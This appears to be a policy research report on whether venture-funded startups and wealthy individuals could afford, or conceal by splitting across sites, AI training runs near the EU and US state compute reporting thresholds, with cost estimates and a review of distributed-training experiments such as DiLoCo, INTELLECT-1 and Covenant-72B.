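# Well-funded startups and wealthy individuals as AI developers near the compute reporting thresholds

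## Who belongs to this tier and which thresholds it may cross

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws with compute thresholds, which use the amount of computation behind an AI model to determine which developers must report to the government or publish safety information. Computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

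The developers that most visibly cross the compute reporting thresholds are very large companies, but a startup with enough venture capital or a very rich individual might cross them too. These developers form an intermediate tier. They can pay for a training run of reportable size, but they lack vast data centres of their own, a large security staff and state backing. Some researchers worry that developers will spread a run over several sites to hide it from regulators. Whether that worry applies to this tier depends on what its members would gain from spreading a run and what they could lose if caught.

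### Compute, clusters and rented chips

To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts its numerical parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, until it predicts the data well. The unit of the arithmetic involved is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A training run is the whole process, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses. (FLOP per second, usually written FLOPS, is the speed of a chip and a different quantity.)

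To train a large model, developers wire thousands of specialised chips into a cluster, because the chips must constantly exchange results over links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Hyperscalers, the companies that own very large data centres, build these clusters for themselves. Other developers can rent chips by the hour from cloud companies and train a large model without owning any hardware.

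Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 and perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At that rate, 16 H100s would need almost two centuries to reach 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 in sixteen weeks would take 10,000 H100s, and reaching 10^25 in the same time would take 1,000.

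### Four tests for membership

The first requirement for this tier is enough money to pay for a training run near or above a legal threshold, chiefly 10^25 FLOP in the EU or 10^26 in the three US states. This excludes hobbyists with a few graphics cards, who would not accidentally reach even 10^22. It also excludes volunteer collectives, at least so far. For example, many contributors on different continents lent chips to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading model.

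The boundary is unclear here because a funded startup, Prime Intellect, organised that run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports a total of about $145 million in venture funding for six startups working on volunteer-style training. Such a company could one day buy enough compute to enter the tier while its volunteers remain below it.

The next test is ownership. Members of the tier rent their chips or own modest clusters, so Google, a hyperscaler, is above it. So is Elon Musk's company xAI, which trained its model Grok 3 at a single site. xAI shows that a wealthy individual can leave the tier by building a large cluster. The leading labs are above the tier even where they rent, because of how much they spend. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion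 on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It estimates $433 million for all of 2023, so a leading lab's budget from three years ago would fit in the tier today.

The third test is security capacity. A developer with few security staff will find it hard to keep secrets from thieves, journalists or departing employees. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that smaller facilities leave fewer traces for investigators, because they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile.

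The last test is whether the developer has state protection. A government project, in China or the United States for instance, can refuse inspectors or classify its work, but a startup cannot. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define a "person" as an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental group acting in concert. These laws can therefore apply to a billionaire who trains a model under their own name, but not to a government. The phrase "acting in concert" may also matter to anyone considering splitting a training run among friendly companies.

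Noeri, a new research startup that Jack Clark described in his newsletter, is a possible member. Whether it could afford a threshold-scale run depends on its funding and on chip prices. Its founders stress models that keep learning after release, and they report that a small model directing other models and tools can beat frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Even with enough money, a startup with that strategy might never want a threshold-scale run.

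### The thresholds

| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP per model | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP per model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP per model | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 FLOP per model | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues: training runs | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring from 10^22 | Proposal |
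| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues: hardware | Monitored facilities only, above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |

A US executive order also required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, sets far stricter limits than any law. The institute estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the draft would allow.

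The three state laws share most of their wording. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, the compute count covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In all three states, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it later abandons the run.

Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Many startups would stay below that threshold for years. A rich individual's AI venture might exceed it even with no income of its own, because "affiliate" includes every company under common control, so revenue from the owner's other businesses could count toward the total.

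No outsider checks the count. Analysts can estimate training compute in two ways, which the EU's Joint Research Centre calls the hardware-based and the parameter-based approach. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of that time they spent on useful work. The second uses a standard formula,

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European line and below the American one. Either way the inputs sit in the developer's own records. California's legislature seems to have seen the difficulty. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 2027 and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer could verify.

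The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP may also be too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as the Chinese news outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He also warned that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models and said that the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June.

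If a strong model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, a startup in the intermediate tier could legally build one in California without reporting it to the state. However, McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a startup without the same methods would presumably need more compute for the same result.

### Training in more than one place

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from another practice that policy debates often confuse with it. In distributed training, one developer trains one model on clusters in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Developers usually do this because a single site may not be able to draw enough electricity. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run spread over data centres beside 23 gas power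 plants and linked by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. (Epoch uses "decentralized" for what this report calls distributed.) Training at several sites is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a developer is hiding anything.

In decentralised training, many independent contributors pool their chips over the internet. INTELLECT-1 is the standard example. The motives are largely political. In slides for a talk on their paper, Kryś and colleagues list open-source ideals and a wish to prevent the concentration of power. The long-term aim is a network with no central operator, which nobody has fully achieved. For now an organiser still coordinates the work, so regulators have someone to contact.

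Both practices rely on low-communication training. Normally, all the chips in a run exchange results after every step. With methods such as DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites exchange summaries of their changes and average their copies. Compression shrinks the summaries further. INTELLECT-1's sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These methods can cut traffic by a factor of several hundred, enough to make ordinary internet connections usable, but training loses some efficiency, and the loss grows with the number of sites.

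Regulators worry about compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run, or the hardware for it, into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold, for example by renting from several cloud companies at once. The name echoes the money-laundering practice of breaking a large deposit into small ones to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Kryś and colleagues think a cloud company might spot compute structuring from the volume and destination of the data leaving its chips, but only if it shared information with its competitors. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try structuring.

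### Avoiding the line, avoiding notice, avoiding punishment

The word "evasion" covers three different aims, and spreading a run over several sites helps with them to very different degrees.

A developer can lawfully stay below a threshold by training a smaller model or training more efficiently. Decentralizing the run does not help. Dean Ball guessed in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that there might be quite a few ways to slice up 10^26 operations, but the legal count is per model, so the slices still add up to 10^26. The total may even rise, because low-communication training wastes some of the work.

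A developer may instead cross the threshold and hope that nobody notices. Spreading the run across sites could help, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres as "increasingly fragile". How much it helps depends on who is looking. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. By the arithmetic above, a 10^25 run needs only a tenth of that hardware over sixteen weeks, so it could fit in one ordinary building without being split. A 10^26 run of the same length would be at the limit of detection, and the developer could get under it by using half the chips for twice as long.

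The regulators that administer today's thresholds are not searching for clusters, and none of the four laws requires anyone to register one. The authorities therefore learn of a run when the developer declares it, or when an employee or supplier talks. A developer can most easily avoid notice by not declaring the run, which works about as well at one site as at twenty. Renting from five cloud companies could even make discovery more likely, since more outsiders would know something about the run.

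Registration would change this calculation. If the treaty draft became law, a 1,000-chip cluster would have to go into a monitored facility, so an evader would have a reason to split it into 63 sets of 16 or fewer chips. Rahman models almost exactly this case, but he describes the evader only as "a well-resourced AI developer" and does not consider what kind of developer that would be.

Finally, a developer may expect to be discovered but hope to avoid punishment. It might argue that the law does not apply to it. New York's act, for instance, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Or it might expect a violation to be hard to prove, since a regulator who finds one small site would still have to show that it was part of a larger run. The consequences depend on the duties and penalties in each statute and, for a startup, also on how its investors and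 customers would react.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No public report describes a startup or wealthy individual hiding a threshold-scale run by spreading it over several sites. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because regulators who rely on developers' own declarations cannot tell whether nobody has tried or somebody has succeeded. The legal record is also short because California's law is less than a year old and nobody can yet have broken New York's or Illinois's.

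The remaining evidence covers only parts of the question. Funding rounds and chip prices indicate who could pay for a concealed training run, but not who wants one. Experiments in training across separate sites help show whether the method works, but the people who ran them worked openly and had no reason to hide. Cost models estimate the price of concealment under assumptions the modeller chooses. Statutes set out the formal penalties, and enforcement records from neighbouring fields (investor fraud, chip smuggling, building and power permits) give some idea of how often small, well-funded firms break rules and how they get caught. Disclosure records show what startups publish about their training runs and how often their secrets leak.

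## Funding and chip prices: can these developers pay for a threshold-scale run?

Several research startups that sell little or nothing raised about a billion dollars each in 2026. At market rates in late November, renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, cost between $9 million and $29 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three American states, costs ten times as much. The richer startups can therefore pay for either, but the final run is only part of the cost of a model, and some of these companies may not want to do a run that large.

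### Startups with little or no revenue

Mirendil (2026), a San Francisco company that builds AI agents to do AI research, announced in November that it had raised $1 billion. It had launched five months earlier with a $200 million seed round (a startup's first large sale of shares), according to Rojas (2026) in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. The company has disclosed no revenue, and Rojas thinks its public case for the new money rests largely on a single training result.

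Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in a single seed round, which it had closed by early December 2026 (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*). Jeff Dean, for many years one of Google's leading engineers, founded the company with three colleagues that August to build AI for research in machine learning, science and engineering. It had 43 people when it announced the round, which came to about $28 million per person.

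Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train large models on much less data, raised $180 million in January and another $1 billion by October. It has no product or revenue (Rojas 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*). Noeri, whose ability to pay was left open above, has much less money. It raised $110 million (Dina 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*) and mostly adapts existing models to customers' tasks.

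Some older startups have raised more. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, has released no research or product. Rojas puts total investment in it at $8 billion, while news outlets had counted roughly $3 billion by April 2025. Reflection AI, which plans to release open models, announced $2 billion in October 2025. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its seed round. By September 2026 its annualized revenue was more than $100 million, far below the $500 million at which the American state laws add heavier duties.

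These companies belong to a group that investors call "neolabs", startups organised around a research idea rather than a product. One count that Rojas cites includes 29 neolabs founded since June 2024, which have raised $23 billion in total. Another includes more than 40 labs and over $40 billion. The average is near $1 billion in both, though a few giant rounds pull it up and the typical neolab surely has less. Fewer than 35% of the neolabs in one of these studies sell anything. On these counts, the tier probably includes a few dozen startups at most, and a regulator could keep a list of them.

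A startup may not yet have all the money it has announced, because investors sometimes pay in stages. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 but paid $1.25 billion at first and the remaining $2.75 billion six months later. Investors can also contribute cloud credits, or expect the startup to spend the money on their chips. Dean writes that Discovery Loop's round has closed, which normally means the investors have signed binding agreements. Mirendil's announcement gives only a total and a list of investors. Google is on that list and also supplies Mirendil with cloud capacity, as Rojas points out, so some of the billion may go back to Google as rent.

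Overlap between investors and suppliers could also make a large run harder to hide. Google or its parent Alphabet has a stake in Mirendil and Discovery Loop, and Alphabet's venture arm GV has one in Flapping Airplanes. Nvidia has backed Mirendil, Noeri and Flapping Airplanes. A startup that rents its chips from a shareholder would struggle to run them for months without that shareholder knowing roughly how much compute it was using.

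### Wealthy backers

A rich individual can skip the funding round and answers to fewer people. Few have tried to train a large model this way, and they have gone about it in quite different ways.

Elon Musk's startup xAI outgrew the tier of developers near the reporting thresholds, and he has since merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, SpaceX is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and rents chips to other developers. It recently cut the rent it charges for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by nearly a third.

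Jeff Bezos became co-chief executive of a startup called Project Prometheus. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that it had $6.2 billion in funding, some of it from Bezos. That would pay for about twenty runs of 10^26 FLOP, even at the high end of the price range. But the company was focused on AI for engineering and manufacturing, and the American laws cover only general-purpose models, so it might spend heavily on compute without training a model the laws cover.

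Liang Wenfeng funded the Chinese lab DeepSeek through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which left it unusually free from outside investors in its early years. DeepSeek trained models near the European compute threshold on a budget that many neolabs could now match. Whether it belongs in this tier of developers today depends on how far the Chinese state would protect it, which is hard to judge from outside.

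Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, bought about 24,000 H100s in 2023 for roughly $500 million. Those chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two to five months, depending on how efficiently the developer used them. McCaleb instead set up a company, Voltage Park, to rent them out. Renting out all the chips at $3.39 an hour each would bring in almost $2 million a day. An owner who uses the chips for a private run gives up that income, so owning a cluster is no cheaper than renting one, at least while rents stay high.

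### What one run costs

The calculation starts from the speed of a chip. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that speeds up training. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. If they manage 40% of it, or 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, then a run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 3.5 million chip-hours.

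A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 35 million. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the rent comes to about $9 million and $88 million.

Both assumptions are now somewhat generous to the developer. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports prices from about $2 to $12 an hour, with a market median near $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, a marketplace that rents out H100s at $2.73, but the range is wide enough that this conflict of interest hardly matters. At the median price, the two runs cost $12 million and $120 million.

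Newer chips do not bring the cost down. Nvidia's B300 has a peak of about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the same format, a little more than twice the H100's. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that it rented for $7.19 an hour on 24 November, according to an index by the compute exchange Liquid Compute. That works out at $3.20 an hour for the work of one H100, close to the H100's median price. The B300 rented for $4.55 an hour a year earlier, so the price of a run on B300s rose almost 60% over the year, even after a 7% fall in November.

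The 40% figure is the weaker assumption. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula C = 6 × N × D gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by the chip-hours gives about 16% of the chips' peak speed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs 8.5 million chip-hours, more than twice the first estimate.

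| Chip and hourly rent | 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak | 10^25 FLOP at V3's rate | 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak | 10^26 FLOP at V3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.50 | $9 million | $21 million | $88 million | $210 million |
| H100 at $3.39 | $12 million | $29 million | $120 million | $290 million |
| B300 at $7.19 | $11 million | $27 million | $110 million | $270 million |

A startup's own accounts suggest that V3's rate is the better guide. Magic, a San Francisco company that builds coding models, trained one model with about half the compute of GPT-3 for roughly $0.5 million, and another with ten times as much for roughly $4 million. These figures come from Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so Magic paid the equivalent of $25 million to $32 million per 10^25 FLOP on chips of the same generation as the B300. A sensible estimate for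 a startup today is therefore about $27 million for the European line and $270 million for the American one. (Hiding the run would add to this.)

A buyer who doesn't compare prices could pay far more. The highest price Narahari lists is about $12.29 per chip-hour, for eight-chip servers from a hyperscaler. At that price, and at V3's rate of FLOP per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1 billion.

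At the central estimate, Mirendil, which has raised $1.2 billion, could buy a run of 10^25 FLOP with about 2% of its funding and a run of 10^26 FLOP with a little under a quarter. The shares are the same for Discovery Loop and nearly the same for Flapping Airplanes. Noeri could afford the smaller run with a quarter of its funding, but the larger one would cost more than twice its total funding.

### Experiments, failed runs and salaries

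Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that developers spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final runs. In these experiments, researchers test new methods at small scale before using them at large scale. This is also true of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Small companies apparently still have to find out what works on their own models, even when larger companies have already tested the methods.

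Some large runs also fail. Magic recalls that its first attempts to train at greater scale "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and that it then worked on bugs, numerical precision and stable infrastructure before scaling up again. Its gains came from tens of separate changes to the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the training objective and the data, each of which had to be tested.

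Neither source gives a ratio that would apply to a neolab. If, for illustration, the final run takes a quarter of the compute budget, a model at the European line costs about $110 million, which is all the money Noeri has raised. A model at the American line costs about $1.1 billion, nearly everything that Mirendil or Discovery Loop has. On this assumption, the neolabs with a billion dollars can train a 10^25 model comfortably, but can train a 10^26 model only once and by risking the whole company, which their investors would certainly know about.

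Salaries matter less. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. At $350,000 each, Discovery Loop's 43 people would cost about $15 million a year. The actual total must be higher because many of them are senior, but it would have to be several times higher to rival the cost of a 10^26 run.

Mirendil's coding model, Mirendil-Base, is the best evidence that a small company can do with much less. One researcher working with AI agents trained it in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. That sum covers small experiments, the final run, data processing and the agents' own use of AI models, according to Rojas. Even if the final run had used all of it, the money would have bought only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the lowest price in the table, and less than half of that at V3's rate. So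 Mirendil-Base is almost certainly below the European threshold.

Mirendil-Base's successors may exceed a reporting threshold. 杨 (2026) reported in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, for the Chinese site DoNews, that Mirendil was training two larger versions in October, one 80% complete and the other 19%. If the larger one is ten times the size of Mirendil-Base, which is only a guess, it would fall between the European and American thresholds. Mirendil has discussed all three models openly, so it does not appear to be hiding anything.

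Funding announcements don't show how much a company will spend on one run. Discovery Loop, for example, has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents test changes to its models and infrastructure. Dean says its experiments are already comparable in scale to those of much larger organisations. A company that works like this could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on compute without any single model coming near a threshold, because the laws count FLOP per model.

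### How many models cross the lines

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* how many models the thresholds would cover. They assumed that the world's compute for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to train models for release. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute.

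The median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 51 to 119. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median was 24 and the interval 12 to 38. When the forecast was made, public estimates were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26.

The forecast is hard to compare with what happened because most compute figures are outsiders' estimates. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used for its models have typically been too high. Like McCandlish, he put most of the company's 2026 models under 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning based their forecast on Epoch AI's database of such estimates. A count made the same way today could therefore include models that are really below the American threshold, and the forecast of 24 might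 appear to come true when it had not.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. The forecast doesn't obviously account for this. It assumes that developers who get more compute will use it to train larger models, in the same proportions as before, but a developer with better algorithms may prefer to spend the extra compute on experiments or on serving customers. At the highest price in the table above, a 10^26 run costs about 3% of what Anthropic is estimated to have spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic could clearly have paid for larger runs but mostly chose not to do them.

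A startup with excellent methods has little reason to approach 10^26 FLOP. Magic used about one fiftieth as much compute as DeepSeek to train a model that predicts unseen text as well as the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The same comparison implies that DeepSeek used roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain V4 Pro, which is just under the European threshold before any later training is counted. Startups can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but not enough to close a tenfold gap in resources.

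The developers in this tier most likely to cross the American threshold are therefore those with a lot of money and ordinary methods. xAI may be the precedent, since Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. A wealthy newcomer in a hurry could make up for weak methods with more chips, and so count as a frontier developer under the law with a weaker model than some the law doesn't cover.

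It is also unclear from the forecast how many of those models will come from small companies. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run of a year takes between 5% and 50% of all training compute, which leaves room for two to 20 developers at that scale. They expected the number to rise, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. xAI has since outgrown the tier. Inflection is a poor example of the trend because it had already dropped out of the race in 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff.

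### Whether the chips can be had

Finishing a run at the American reporting threshold in sixteen weeks takes about 13,000 H100s or 5,700 B300s at 40% of peak performance. At V3's rate, it takes about 32,000 H100s or 14,000 B300s. The earlier figure of 10,000 H100s assumes a little over half of peak. Most advertised hourly prices are for single chips, and a startup cannot assemble a cluster this large from those. It has to find a cloud company with a large block free at the right time, and usually has to commit for a year or more.

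Renting a cluster for such a run was very difficult in the spring of 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps AI labs find clusters, compared it to buying drugs. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of servers by late November. One cause was a new American rule requiring data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to hold a US licence for advanced American chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese customers. Data centres in Asia that had served Chinese companies began to offer their spare capacity to buyers in the United States and Western Europe, and the head of Liquid Compute expects rents to keep falling, Stan reports.

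Buying chips is slower than renting them, because new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. A startup that raised its money in November and ordered chips the same day might not receive them until the following summer or autumn, so it would have to rent until then.

Chinese startups now find it harder to pay for a threshold-scale run. They have lost much of their access to rented chips abroad, and a single B300 server, which normally holds eight chips, now costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. A run of 10^25 FLOP over sixteen weeks would take about 72 servers even at 40% of peak performance. Buying them at that price would cost almost $245 million, while an American competitor would pay $11 million in rent. Chinese startups smaller than DeepSeek therefore probably can't afford such a run unless they can still rent chips abroad.

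Some startups now have more chips than they can use. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, from December, cites brokers who have seen AI startups quietly trying to offload capacity they had committed to rent. This was not visible in funding figures, which don't show whether a startup that has spent $200 million on servers is training a model on them or trying to sublet them. Subletting also weakens one of the few ways an investigator could trace a developer. The cloud company knows who signed the contract, but it may never have dealt with the developer training on the sublet chips.

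## Training experiments across separate sites: who ran them and what was lost

A startup that cannot find one large block of chips could rent several smaller blocks in different cities and train a single model across them. Researchers have shown since 2023 that this works, with little loss when there are few sites. But the largest model that volunteers have trained this way used only about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. Prime Intellect, a startup with extensive experience in the technique, returned to a single cluster for its most ambitious model.

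### How DiLoCo works

In ordinary training, chips exchange gradients after every step, which are long lists of small corrections to the model computed from the training data. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, these exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years over a typical home connection.

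Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method that cuts this traffic. It runs in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. Each site i trains its copy alone for H steps and ends up with slightly different parameters, θᵢ.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The k sites exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k.
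5. A second optimiser uses Δ to update θ, and every site begins the next round from the result.

The second optimiser has momentum, so it carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the next one. Douillard and colleagues got poor results when they averaged the copies without momentum.

Rarer exchanges cost quality because the copies drift apart. Each site sees different data, and the average of several good sets of parameters can be worse than any one of them. With a model of 150 million parameters, exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut the traffic twentyfold but raised perplexity by 2.9%. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.)

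In the main experiment of 2023, eight sites exchanged updates every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better). Ordinary training with the same compute and data, in the same time, reached 15.30. The method therefore seemed to remove almost all the traffic between sites without making the model worse. But the largest model in the study had only 400 million parameters, and the sites started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way.

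### What it costs to add sites

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how the extra prediction error from training across sites changes with model size. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and then checked their forecasts on larger ones. Each "site" was a separate copy of the model on Google's own chips, and the copies exchanged updates every 30 steps. Models of the same size always trained on the same amount of data. The table gives the extra error compared with ordinary training.

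| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

A gap of 1.1% sounds trivial, but the error falls very slowly as compute grows. In this study the error of ordinary training was proportional to N^−0.095, where N is the number of parameters. Each model saw 20 tokens per parameter, so compute, C = 6 × N × D, grew with the square of N, and the error was proportional to C^−0.048. Closing a gap of 1.1% therefore takes

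1.011^(1 ÷ 0.048) ≈ 1.26 times the compute.

Epoch AI, working from the same study, estimates that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at one. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results, including those for small models, which lose the most, implies about 1.6. So 1.5 is a reasonable working figure, though probably slightly too high for a large model. It would be too low for sites that exchange updates much less often than every 30 steps.

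Training with DiLoCo across two sites gave slightly better results than ordinary training at the larger model sizes. DiLoCo on a single site also beat ordinary training, because of its extra momentum step, and did as well as two sites at 10 billion parameters. A developer with one cluster can therefore get the same benefit without splitting the run.

The extra compute counts towards the legal thresholds. A model that would take 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train at one site would take about 10^25 across eight, so a developer who split the run to avoid notice could push it over the European threshold. If a one-site run of 10^25 FLOP costs $27 million, as estimated earlier, matching its quality across eight sites would cost roughly $13 million more. At the American threshold, the difference would be about $135 million.

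Training across more sites takes more compute. Epoch AI's naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much, though nobody has tested the relationship at anywhere near that many sites.

### Two runs over the internet

In autumn 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty donors in five countries lent up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Each server took 100 training steps in the 38 minutes between exchanges, and the team reduced each number in an update from 32 bits to 8 before sending it.

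Distance slowed the training more than the method did. When all the servers were in the United States, an exchange took under two minutes and the chips spent 96% of the time computing. When servers in Europe and Asia were included, an exchange took nearly eight minutes and the share fell to 83%. Donors joined and left throughout the 42 days, mostly without trouble, but when four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team had to restart from a saved copy.

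It is hard to tell how much quality INTELLECT-1 lost by being trained across separate sites. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's LLaMA-13B, a somewhat larger model trained on the same number of tokens in an ordinary cluster, scored 46.9%, and the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 35.1%. The three models used different data and training recipes, so the gap does not isolate the effect of distance.

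In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join. A blockchain-based system scored each contribution by how much it improved the model's predictions and rewarded the contributors. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with at most 20 in any one round.

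The team compressed its updates much more than Prime Intellect had. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each number and 12 for its position, and saved the remainder to add to later updates. This made each update 146 times smaller. Participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

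Even after compression, each update was about 2 GB, and every participant had to download updates from up to 19 others. Downloading nearly 40 GB in 70 seconds requires a link of more than 4 gigabits per second. Rented servers often have links that fast, but homes rarely do. The paper gives the download limit as 500 megabits per second, probably a slip for megabytes.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B at 65.6%, although it was trained on little more than half as many tokens. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so better data may explain some of Covenant-72B's performance. The run's main loss was speed. Its batch sizes and average participation imply about 80 days of training, or roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP per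 second. At that pace, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than four years.

Lidin and colleagues also tested a checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the startup Nous Research was training over the internet. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions.

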